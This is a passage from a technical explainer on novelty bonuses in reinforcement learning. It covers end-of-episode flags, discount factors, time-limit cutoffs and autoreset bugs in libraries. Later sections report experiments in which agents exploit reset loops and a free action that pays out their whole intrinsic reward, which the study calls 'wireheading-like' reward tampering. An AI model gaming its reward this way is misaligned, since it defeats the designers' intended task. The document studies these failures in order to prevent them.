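| Estimated V_E | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Estimated V_I | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Extrinsic advantage | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Novelty advantage | 0.233 | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| Sum of advantages | 0.433 | 0.17 | 0 |

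The extrinsic return for step 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Step 2 ends the game, so its extrinsic return is only its own reward of 1, and the return for step 1 is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The novelty return for step 3 is 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. The sum continues backwards through the game over, so the return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.37 for step 2 and 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.37 = 1.733 for step 1. If the flag also applied to novelty, the return for step 2 would be only 0.2.

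If the programmer forgets the flag on the score, the extrinsic return for step 2 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62. The extra 1.62 is the discounted value of the game that starts after the reset. It raises the extrinsic advantage of the fatal action from 0.2 to 1.82, so the next update makes that action much more likely.

The table uses the simplest kind of advantage, the return minus the estimate. Burda and colleagues use a smoothed version, *generalized advantage estimation*. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast routines for these calculations, writes it as a running sum. With a single flag for the end of an episode, it is

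δ_t = r_t + γ (1 − d_t) V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ (1 − d_t) A_{t+1}

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far into the future the sum extends. Burda and colleagues use 0.95, but the advantages in the table are for λ = 1.

An episodic return needs the flag in both lines. If the programmer leaves it out of the second line, the extrinsic advantage of step 2 becomes 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.11, so a worse-than-expected start to the new episode counts against an action from the old one. For the non-episodic novelty return, neither line should include the flag.

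### What changed when the agent also saw the score

After the runs on novelty alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues added the game's score and compared three designs:

- an episodic return for novelty, with one value head for the total
- an episodic return for novelty, with two value heads
- a non-episodic return for novelty, with two value heads

Every design used an episodic return for the score and a value of 0.99 for both discount factors. The researchers tried each design with and without memory in the policy network, in five runs each.

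Agents again found more rooms with the non-episodic novelty return than with the episodic one, but the advantage was smaller than in the runs without a score. Burda and colleagues think the score probably preserved useful behaviour after the novelty bonus for that behaviour had faded. The average score was about the same with either novelty return, despite the extra rooms.

When both returns were episodic, a network with two value heads did slightly worse than a network with one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because two heads give the network more to learn from and because the task reward function stays fixed while the novelty bonus keeps changing. They kept two heads in later experiments because combining episodic and non-episodic returns requires them.

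Yuan and colleagues got a different result on a maze game from the *Procgen* suite. They compared agents trained on the sum of the two rewards with agents that had two value heads and summed the advantages. The agents with two heads did better, both in a single fixed maze and across 200 layouts. The benefit was clearest in the single maze, where an agent trained on the score alone never found the goal. With 200 mazes, such an agent reached the goal half the time, and adding a bonus did not significantly improve on that.

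Yuan and colleagues argue that a single estimate of the summed reward can become blurred, and that separate estimates give cleaner learning. That benefit could appear even if both returns ended at the same point. Their result therefore supports using two value heads, but it doesn't show that the novelty return should continue past a game over.

### Choosing the two discount factors

Rewards in *Montezuma's Revenge* can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its value, and with 0.999 it keeps about 74%. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999, while keeping the one for novelty at 0.99, greatly improved the agents' performance.

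Raising the discount factor for novelty to 0.999 as well made performance worse. This conflicts with the runs on novelty alone, in which agents found more rooms at 0.999 than at 0.99. Burda and colleagues acknowledge a conflict but describe the earlier runs inconsistently. When discussing the discount factors, they write that the higher value made no significant difference in those runs. They do not explain why adding the score would reverse the effect.

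The discount factor for novelty sets how far ahead the agent looks, but it also affects the size of each bonus, because the system divides bonuses by the standard deviation of the novelty returns. A higher factor adds more future bonuses to each return, which usually makes the returns vary more, so each bonus shrinks. Changing the factor can therefore also shift the balance between novelty and score. The published comparison does not separate these effects.

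Chance may also have affected this result. The large difference between five-run and ten-run averages mentioned earlier appeared when the researchers reran the best setting from this comparison. The finding that a discount factor of 0.999 is too high for novelty is therefore less certain than later code's default of 0.99 might suggest.

As in Alice's example, a discount factor of 0.99 also limits the effect of a non-episodic return, because novelty far from the start adds little to the value of restarting.

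### What the score of 8,152 measures

The complete RND agent averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a novelty bonus. This difference is not evidence for a non-episodic return, because only the RND agent had a novelty bonus. The comparison that changed only whether the novelty return was episodic found similar average scores.

In another comparison, Burda and colleagues kept the two value heads and the non-episodic novelty return but replaced the RND bonus with the error in predicting features of the next observation. This agent averaged 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated an action at random and the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

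The amount of computation also mattered. An agent whose policy network had memory averaged 10,070 points when it trained on 1,024 copies of the game at once.

### When the clock ends the episode

The end flag in the rollout marked a game over. A time-limit cutoff also resets the game, but it calls for a different learning target. In the small game, suppose the 100-move limit stops the agent one room away from the treasure. Its current state is worth 8 in future points, the start room is worth 3, and the last move earned nothing. With γ = 0.9, the target for that move could be

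- 0, if the algorithm treats the cutoff as a game over
- 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, if it continues from the state where the clock stopped the agent
- 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, if it continues from the start of the next episode

A target of 0 would teach the agent that almost reaching the treasure is worthless. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) calls this a common mistake and recommends continuing from the cut-off state when the limit serves only to give the agent more varied experience.

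In a test on *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, an agent that continued from the cut-off state learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Its training episodes lasted only 200 steps.

Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as in a game scored on what the player achieves in 100 moves. A target of 0 is then correct, but the agent also needs to see how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues describe a game in which the agent can stay where it is for 0 points or jump for 1 point. After the jump it is trapped and loses 1 point on every further step. The best strategy is to jump on the last step, but an agent can't learn this if it can't tell that step from the others. In *Hopper*, agents that could see the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward at the end.

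*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice for a car race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a true end, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later. If it is only a cutoff, the car should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer.

### Novelty after a cutoff

When a time limit cuts off an episode, a non-episodic novelty return can reasonably continue from either the state the agent had reached or the start state of the next episode. In the earlier pit example, future novelty is 5 on the far side and 2 at the start room. If time runs out just as the agent gets across, the target, excluding the bonus for the last step, is 4.5 if the return continues from the far side and 1.8 if it continues from the start room.

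If the return at a time limit includes the estimated value of the last state reached, the agent learns as if the episode had continued. It gets credit for the position it reached, including novelty it had no time to collect. This suits a designer who wants behaviour that would make sense without a time limit.

Continuing from the start room matches training, where the agent has to begin again. It also fits Burda and colleagues' argument that the return should cover the novelty the agent could find across several episodes. But the last move of every episode then leads to the same start room, so crossing the pit on that move earns no more future novelty than standing still. If the agent can't see the clock, its target for the crossing will also be 4.5 on some attempts and 1.8 on others, and its estimate will settle between them.

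An agent can't make a fixed time limit arrive sooner, so neither choice alone creates a quick reset loop. But continuing the score's value estimate from the start of the next episode would again let points from one episode count toward another.

The table shows which value the algorithm should add after the last reward in each case.

| What stops the sum | Score, episodic return | Novelty, non-episodic return |
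|---|---|---|
| Game over | nothing | V_I of the next start state |
| Time-limit cutoff, limit not part of the task | V_E of the cut-off state | V_I of the cut-off state or of the next start state |
| Time-limit cutoff, limit part of the task | nothing | V_I of the next start state |
| End of the rollout, episode still running | V_E of the next state | V_I of the next state |

### Bootstrapping from the wrong state

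Using this table requires knowing which state the program receives after an episode ends. Training programs usually run many copies of a game at once, and the software restarts each copy automatically when its episode ends. *The Value of Autoresetting* describes two ways to do this.

In *same-step* mode, the copy restarts immediately. The program receives the new episode's first observation, and the old episode's last observation goes into a separate field. In *next-step* mode, the program receives the old episode's last observation, and the copy restarts on the following call.

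Each mode can lead to a different mistake. In same-step mode, a program that bootstraps from the observation it receives after a cutoff will use the value of the new start room. In the treasure example, this would make the score's target 2.7 instead of 7.2. In next-step mode, the recorded sequence contains an extra step from the end of one episode to the start of the next. The agent's action did not cause that step, so the program should not train the policy on it.

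The novelty bonus can also be wrong, because RND computes it from the observation that follows the action. If that observation already belongs to the new episode, the agent receives the bonus for the familiar start room on the step where it died. The predictor network never trains on the observation of the death, and the agent gets no bonus for any novelty in it.

CleanRL's *Random Network Distillation (RND)* documents a mismatch of this kind. CleanRL is a collection of compact reinforcement learning programs. Its version of RND runs on simulation software that returned the old episode's last observation where the *Gym* library returned the new episode's first, so the last state was off by one step. The developers report that this did not seem to affect performance. Their agent scored 7,100 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 8,152 for the original, but they could do only one run, which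 took about 250 hours. Results in this game vary so much that one run can't rule out a moderate effect.

### Clearing the record on the wrong flag

An episodic bonus needs its own reset flag. The learning system should clear the novelty record at every reset, including resets caused by a time limit, but should end the extrinsic return only when the task actually ends. If a program uses one flag for both, it will handle at least one of them incorrectly whenever a cutoff is not part of the task.

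Suppose the program clears the record only after a game over. An agent that survives until the cutoff keeps its old record in the next episode and gets no bonus for squares it has already visited. An agent that dies starts with an empty record and can collect those bonuses again. Under a non-episodic return, this rewards the agent for dying just before time runs out.

Clearing the record too often causes the opposite problem. Some programs treat the loss of a life as the end of an episode, even though the game continues. If the record is cleared each time, an agent that covers the same 20 squares in each of three lives collects 60 first-visit bonuses instead of 20. If the return continues until the game ends, the agent can renew the bonuses by losing a life.

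Other mistakes have similar effects. If the program clears the record at the end of each 128-step rollout, familiar squares earn the bonus again without a reset. If many copies share one record, a reset in one can renew the bonus in all of them.

When an episode ends, the program should compute the bonus for the last state, then clear the record, then add the new episode's start state to it. If the program clears the record first, the last state earns a full bonus however often the agent has visited it, and that state stays in the new episode's record.

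### What current libraries provide

*Gymnasium*, the maintained successor to Gym, sends separate signals for episodes that end because of the state (*termination*) and episodes that end because of a time limit (*truncation*). Towers and colleagues explain that Gym did not clearly separate the two. Many learning programs still combine the signals into one, so using Gymnasium does not guarantee that a program handles them correctly.

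Gymnasium's restart behaviour has also changed. An older page, Farama Foundation's *Vector*, describes a version in which the first observation of a new episode replaced the final observation of the old one, and the library stored that final observation elsewhere. Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* says that since version 1.1 the built-in tools have supported next-step, same-step and disabled modes. The usual function for creating many copies of an environment now defaults to next-step. A program written for the older behaviour could therefore read the wrong observation without producing an error.

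Other libraries made different choices. The wrapper that connects the robot simulator ManiSkill to Gymnasium always uses same-step mode (*Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*). PyTorch's documentation describes a tool that puts the true last observation back in its place. Gym versions before 0.22 did not return that observation, so the tool inserts a missing-data marker instead. This is safer than silently using the next start state because the program can detect that the observation is missing.

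In rl-triton, the program passes separate flags for a game over and a cutoff, and supplies the value of the cut-off state. Zehnder warns that the value stored in the next position can't serve as the continuation value because it belongs to the next episode. For non-episodic novelty, however, the designer wants that stored value after a game over. By the library's formulas, a designer could get both returns by calling the routine once for the score with the flags and once for novelty with every flag set to 0. Zehnder also compared rl-triton with PufferLib 3.0, whose advantage routine takes one flag for both endings and doesn't accept a continuation value.

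Not every program called RND uses the method from the paper. DI-engine's *RND* states that, for simplicity, its version leaves out the non-episodic novelty return, the two value heads and the separate discount factors. This version adds a weighted bonus to the score reward and trains on the sum. *ppo rnd*, the documentation of a small library, lists discount factors of 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty, with a separate weight for each advantage. RLeXplore, the library by Yuan and colleagues, computes bonuses separately from the learning algorithm, so the return depends on which algorithm a researcher uses with it. A result for "RND" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report how the return treats each kind of episode ending.

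### When the sum still favours novelty

An agent with separate estimates can still give up points for novelty, because it maximises the sum of the two estimates. Suppose one path is worth 3 in points and 0.2 in novelty, and another is worth 1 in points and 2.5 in novelty. The agent takes the second path because its total is 3.5 rather than 3.2, and so loses 2 points. It will keep preferring that path unless the novelty bonus shrinks.

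A designer can change the weights on task reward and novelty, but the right balance varies from task to task. DI-engine's developers had to multiply the reward for reaching the goal by 1,000 in a simple MiniGrid room. Without that factor, their agent never learned to reach the goal because novelty made up too much of the total reward.

The sum can also give novelty too little weight. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to save two of its four keys for two doors near the end, which means giving up the immediate points for using them earlier. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus was too small to make up for those points, so the agent rarely saved the keys.

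Chen, Hong and colleagues, in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, replace the fixed balance with a constraint. Let J_E(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let J_{E+I}(π) be its expected return from both rewards. Their method, *EIPO*, aims to

maximise J_{E+I}(π), subject to J_E(π) = the highest possible J_E

Among the policies that are best at the task, the agent should choose the one that also finds the most novelty. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The exploring policy learns from the reward

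(1 + α) e_t + i_t

where α is a number of at least 0 that the algorithm adjusts during training. If the exploring policy earns less task reward than the comparison policy, α rises and points count for more. If it earns more, α falls and novelty gains influence. For the two paths above, any α greater than 0.15 makes the agent choose the path worth 3 points.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that one method would outscore another, with 0.5 meaning that neither had an advantage. Against PPO trained on the score alone, the probability was 0.49 for ordinary RND and 0.65 for EIPO. EIPO had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In some games, α fell late in training, which suggests that the agent still benefited from more exploration at that stage.

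EIPO's gain was less clear in the games where exploration matters most, those where RND beat PPO trained without a bonus. Its average there was somewhat higher than RND's, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. EIPO also gave less consistent gains with a different curiosity bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that this bonus may have been weaker, or that α's starting value and adjustment speed may need tuning for each bonus.

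EIPO adjusts the weight given to novelty, but the designer still has to decide where each return stops. The constraint requires the agent to do as well as the best policy under the designer's chosen task return. If that return is non-episodic, the best policy may be a reset loop, and the exploring policy would then have to match the loop's return.

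## Experiments with resets inside an episode

Some resets restore only part of the situation while the episode continues. For instance, a fall might send the player back to the start of a level whose doors stay open. The end flag d stays at 0, so the algorithm treats the step like any other. Experiments published in 2026 cover two such cases. In one, the agent could reset part of its own reward, and in the other, a wrong step returned it to the start and changed nothing else.

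### A reward with a ceiling

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, trained PPO agents with an intrinsic reward modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has four *needs*, numbers between 0 and 1 that start every episode at 0.5. Four kinds of event relieve them: seeing a view that is new in this episode, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or opening a box. Some needs grow back over time. The *drive* adds up the squares of the needs, each multiplied by a weight:

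V(h) = w_1 h_1² + w_2 h_2² + w_3 h_3² + w_4 h_4²

The reward is the amount by which the drive falls in one step:

i_t = V(h_t) − V(h_{t+1})

The reward is negative when the drive rises. The need for new views makes the reward partly an episodic novelty bonus, but the reward for a new view is only as large as the need that has built up.

A computer search chose how far each event relieves its need, how fast each need grows back, and the weight of each need. It tried 120 candidate rewards, trained agents with each one on two MiniGrid tasks, and favoured rewards that helped the agents learn. The selected reward has weights of 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406. Every need starts an episode at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.25 times the sum of the weights, or 0.64. The first pickup empties its need and earns 0.632 × 0.25, or about 0.16. That need never grows back, so later pickups in the episode earn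 nothing. The same is true of drops and door changes. Only the need for new views refills, taking about 258 steps to go from 0 to 1.

The total an agent can earn this way in one episode has a ceiling. When the rewards are added up, every drive value except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

(V_0 − V_1) + (V_1 − V_2) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T) = V_0 − V_T

All four weights are positive, so the final drive V_T can't be below 0 and the total can't exceed V_0 = 0.64. Suppose the agent relieves everything at once and earns 0.64. If the drive then grows back to 0.05, the agent loses 0.05, and relieving the drive again only recovers that loss. With discounting, the agent ends up with slightly less than 0.64, because the loss comes before the gain.

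A reset loop increases the return only if the reset renews the reward, and here the agent incurs a penalty for every renewal within the episode. When the episode ends, however, the needs go back to 0.5 without a penalty. An agent trained on a non-episodic return could therefore collect up to another 0.64 in every new episode. Metoyer's agents learned from an episodic return, so they had no such loop to exploit.

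The selected reward helped agents learn. On a task that the search had not used, agents trained with it had a success rate of 0.457, averaged over training, compared with 0.064 for agents with an episodic count bonus and 0.004 for agents without an intrinsic reward.

### A free action that empties every need

MiniGrid includes an action called "done" that has no effect in these tasks. In a further test on DoorKey-8x8, where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, Metoyer made this action set all four needs to zero, which gave the agent the whole current drive as a reward. By taking the action on the first step, the agent could collect 0.64, the most intrinsic reward it could get in the entire episode.

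The search had never included this shortcut. Before running the test, Metoyer published a prediction that learning would collapse because the payoff for pressing at the start was positive. The table compares 20 training runs with the changed action and 20 without it. The *learning-curve area* is the average success rate during training, so a run scores higher if it learns sooner.

| | "Done" has no effect | "Done" empties every need |
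|---|---|---|
| Mean learning-curve area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Presses per episode, all of training | 0.6 | 52.4 |
| Presses per episode, last 10% of training | 0.0 | 39.4 |
| Share of steps spent pressing, last 10% | 0.004% | 7.9% |
| Mean intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The agents with the shortcut also did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward, whose area was 0.286. That figure comes from runs with different random seeds, and Metoyer did not plan a formal test of the difference.

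The press counts are weaker evidence than they look, because a failing episode can last 640 steps and an agent choosing at random among seven actions would press on 14.3% of them. Late in training, the agents pressed less often than that. Metoyer had decided beforehand to call the behaviour "wireheading-like" (*wireheading* is another term for reward tampering) if agents pressed more than once per episode and learned clearly less than agents without the intrinsic reward. Metoyer acknowledges that a random policy would also meet the press criterion, and relies mainly on the drop in learning.

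The shortcut raised the intrinsic reward by only 0.045 per episode. Reaching the goal in 20 steps earns a task reward of about 0.97, and the agent could have earned both by pressing once and then walking to the goal. The need for new views would grow back only slightly, which lowers the total by about 0.003. The reward formula gives such an episode about 1.61 before discounting, compared with at most 0.64 for any episode that never reaches the goal.

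### A failure of learning

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an earlier and more detailed study of this puzzle, used a hand-designed reward with three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. All three needs grew back at the same rate, and the ceiling was 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. On DoorKey-8x8, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without the shortcut and in 2 of 80 with it. On KeyCorridorS3R1, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball, they solved it in 20 of 20 runs without the shortcut and in 0 of 20 with it.

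To test whether the reward favoured giving up on the task, Metoyer generated 200 layouts of each environment, found the shortest solution to each, and calculated what an agent would earn by following it. On the best routes with the shortcut, the agent would press it once or twice, still solve the task, and earn a discounted return of at least 1.46 on every layout. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts, they earned about 0.69 to 0.72.

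An exact calculation on a smaller grid gave similar results. The best policy pressed once if the needs grew slowly and twice if they grew faster, and reached the goal either way. The shortcut added only 0.012 to 0.048 in value.

The loop with the key and the pit is a different problem from DoorKey, which a better learning algorithm would solve. Under a non-episodic formulation, the loop had a higher return than the route to the treasure, so a better algorithm would settle into it more reliably. A designer can tell the two problems apart by calculating what the loop and the intended behaviour each earn under the reward and return used in training. If the loop earns more, the objective needs to change, and if it earns less, the problem lies in how the agent learns.

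Metoyer made the layout calculations after the experiments, and they assume an agent that can see the whole map. The trained agents saw only a 7 × 7 area, so their best possible policy might earn less. But the agents without the shortcut had the same limited view and usually solved the task. With the shortcut available, their policies would have earned more than 0.75 without ever pressing it.

Metoyer suggests an explanation for the agents' failure but did not test it. A nearly random agent presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it already collects almost all of the intrinsic reward. The agent then learns little from that reward except when to press. Each press also gives an immediate signal, while the agent rarely reaches the goal. Because training rescales all the signals in a batch together, the signals from presses may drown out the occasional success.

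The training logs fit this account. Of the 80 agents with the shortcut, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps, and 77 of these later failed. Most of the 77 had found the goal by chance and never learned from it, and only 7 had partly learned to reach it before their performance declined.

In the later study's formula, three of the four needs never grow back, so pressing at the start uses up the rewards for the first pickup, drop and door change. The agent then gets no bonus for picking up the key. This could be another reason the intrinsic reward stopped helping, but it doesn't explain why agents did worse than with no intrinsic reward.

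### A small charge and a second loop

Metoyer also penalized agents for each press. The table shows results from 20 runs at each penalty level, with needs that took 160 steps to grow from 0 to 1.

| Charge per press | Runs that solved DoorKey | Learning-curve area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 |
| Shortcut unavailable | 20 of 20 | 0.901 |

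Unlike the reset loops calculated earlier, this one gave no advantage that the charge had to cancel, and a modest charge was enough. On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing once the charge exceeds about 0.011. At a charge of 0.01, the trained agents still pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total charge of 0.27. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a charge of 0.1, but all 20 did. The study tested no charges between 0.01 and 0.1, so it does not show where in that range the agents' behavior changes.

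Even without the shortcut, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. No run did this when the needs took 160 steps to refill, but 9 of 20 did at 40 steps and 18 of 20 at 30 steps. This loop lost reward. In recordings of agents whose needs refilled in 20 steps, the intrinsic return was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because the agents relieved one need while the other two stayed high. On KeyCorridorS3R1, agents repeated pickups early in training, but almost all stopped, and every run solved the task.

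Both studies used one learning algorithm with nearly fixed settings. Metoyer notes that the result may depend on the setting that encourages random behaviour, since the failing agents stayed close to random. The earlier study's program also missed door events during the first episode of each copy of the environment. The later study corrected this and again found a collapse, although with a different reward.

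Neither study let an agent clear a novelty record. Metoyer lists this among the untested cases, and it could be more serious because such a record has no upper limit. In the earlier E3B example, a corridor state earned 0.24 once it was familiar and 10 with an empty record. An agent that could clear the record without penalty would earn about 10 every two steps by clearing it and stepping into the corridor again. Unlike pressing "done", this loop could yield the most reward of any strategy.

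### Falling off a hidden path

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested agents on *MysteryPath*, a grid with an invisible path from a fixed start to a visible goal. An agent that steps off the path falls and goes back to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and the next episode has a different path. The agent therefore has to find the path by trial and error and remember it from one fall to the next.

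A fall does not clear E3B's episodic record, so the squares the agent has already visited still count as familiar, and it gets no new bonus for returning to the start. It earns more by retracing the safe squares quickly and trying a new one beyond them.

The researchers compared five kinds of neural memory and an agent without memory. GRU and LSTM are long-established designs, while RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer. The table gives success rates near the end of training, averaged over ten runs. In the columns marked "penalty", the agent lost 1/128 of a point for each fall.

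| Memory | No bonus | E3B | NovelD | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty, E3B | Penalty, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| None | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

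Without a bonus, the five memory designs performed about equally. Adding the E3B bonus raised RetNet's success rate from 0.16 to 0.56 but GRU's only from 0.14 to 0.18, and the success rate of the agent without memory fell from 0.06 to 0.00. The bonus sends every agent to untried squares, but only an agent that remembers which squares were safe can use what it finds. The weight on the bonus does not seem to explain GRU's small gain, because varying it over a tenfold range did not raise GRU's success rate.

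The researchers also checked whether the bonus made the agents' memories more informative. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the memory whether a neighbouring square the agent had tested was on the path. For GatedDeltaNet, E3B more than tripled the success rate but barely changed the classifier's accuracy. This suggests the bonus changed where the agent went more than what it stored, though the check used only two runs per setting.

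Every E3B agent in the study kept its record when it fell, so the results don't show how much of the benefit depends on keeping it. If the system had cleared the record at each fall, an agent could have renewed its bonus by stepping off the path on purpose, as in the reset loops calculated earlier.

### How a small penalty stopped exploration

With the penalty and no bonus, every kind of agent ended with a success rate of 0.00. The agents learned to avoid falling, but they moved at random on squares they had learned were safe until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps of training.

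Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent can avoid falls. That is true of an agent that knows the path, but this one has to discover a new path in every episode and will usually fall a few times. Even so, staying safe is a poor choice. In the runs where the researchers counted falls, the GatedDeltaNet agents with E3B and the penalty fell about 7 times per episode, losing 0.05 points, and reached the goal 63% of the time. Before discounting, they earned about 0.58 per episode, while the agents that stayed safe earned 0. As with Metoyer's shortcut, the agents that stayed safe settled on a worse policy than they could have learned.

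Both bonuses got the agents exploring again, and in the runs listed in the paper, agents first reached the goal within 10,000 steps. The researchers conclude that the bonuses did not work simply by outweighing the penalty. NovelD's average bonus per step was 0.3 times the penalty for one fall, yet it worked as well as E3B, whose average was 2.6 times the penalty.

This comparison is less convincing than it seems, because the agent receives bonuses throughout the episode but is penalized only when it falls. An average bonus per step of 0.3 times the penalty for a fall adds up to about 38 times that penalty over 128 steps. The GatedDeltaNet agents with NovelD fell about 7 times per episode, so their total bonus may have outweighed their penalties.

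Another version of the task gave a reward for re-entering known squares, up to 0.1 per episode, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, success rates for the five memory designs fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. With E3B, they returned to about the level of the original task. When the task rewarded progress along the path directly, RetNet reached 0.75 without a bonus and 0.61 with E3B.

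### What each reset renews

The two kinds of reset restore almost opposite parts of the situation. The table compares both with the end of an episode. This comparison is an inference from experiments that used different tasks, rewards and agents, because no experiment has varied these resets within one environment.

| | Pressing "done" on DoorKey | Falling on MysteryPath | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
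| Agent's position | unchanged | back to the start | back to the start |
| Layout or hidden path | unchanged | unchanged | new |
| Record of what the agent has seen this episode | kept | kept | cleared |
| Effect on the intrinsic reward | pays out the whole current drive | renews nothing | restores the needs to 0.5 or makes every state novel again |

Pressing "done" gives the agent all of the intrinsic reward at once. When the agent falls, it loses its position but keeps everything it has learned about the path. The same intrinsic reward becomes available again without extra effort only when the episode ends.

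Separate value heads would not solve the problems in either experiment, because they rely on the end flag to treat the two returns differently. When an agent presses "done" or falls off the path, the flag is 0 and both returns continue to the next state. This conclusion comes from the formulas for the two returns. Neither experiment tested separate heads, since both research teams trained on the sum of task reward and bonus.

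A designer could flag these resets, but ending the return there would make matters worse. On MysteryPath, the agent would learn that it can earn no more reward in the episode after a fall, although the path is still there and it now knows one square to avoid. With Metoyer's reward, the algorithm would no longer count the losses that follow a press as the needs grow back. Those losses keep the total below the ceiling, so the algorithm would overestimate the value of pressing. The designer has to change the reset itself, by penalizing it, removing it, or preventing it from renewing a bonus.

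### Counting actions across a reset

People who score agents face a related choice when the agent can restart part of a task. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes a set of turn-based games that give the player no instructions. Each game has several levels, and the score for a level compares the player's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and an agent needs 100, it scores 1% for that level.

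According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent can restart the current level at any time but can't return to a completed one, and each restart counts as an action. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the action count *a* as the cumulative number of actions on the level. If that total includes earlier attempts, an agent that explores for 29 actions, restarts and then solves the level in 10 has used 40, and scores about 6% against a baseline of 10. If only the last attempt counted, it would score 100%, and the best strategy would be to explore freely and restart once the solution was clear.

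Both descriptions of how actions are counted come from outside researchers. The foundation's paper does not specify how actions before a restart count. It reports that human testers could restart levels, and that some who had found a solution restarted to finish more efficiently. The comparison with agents is fair only if the human baseline also includes the actions those testers took before restarting.
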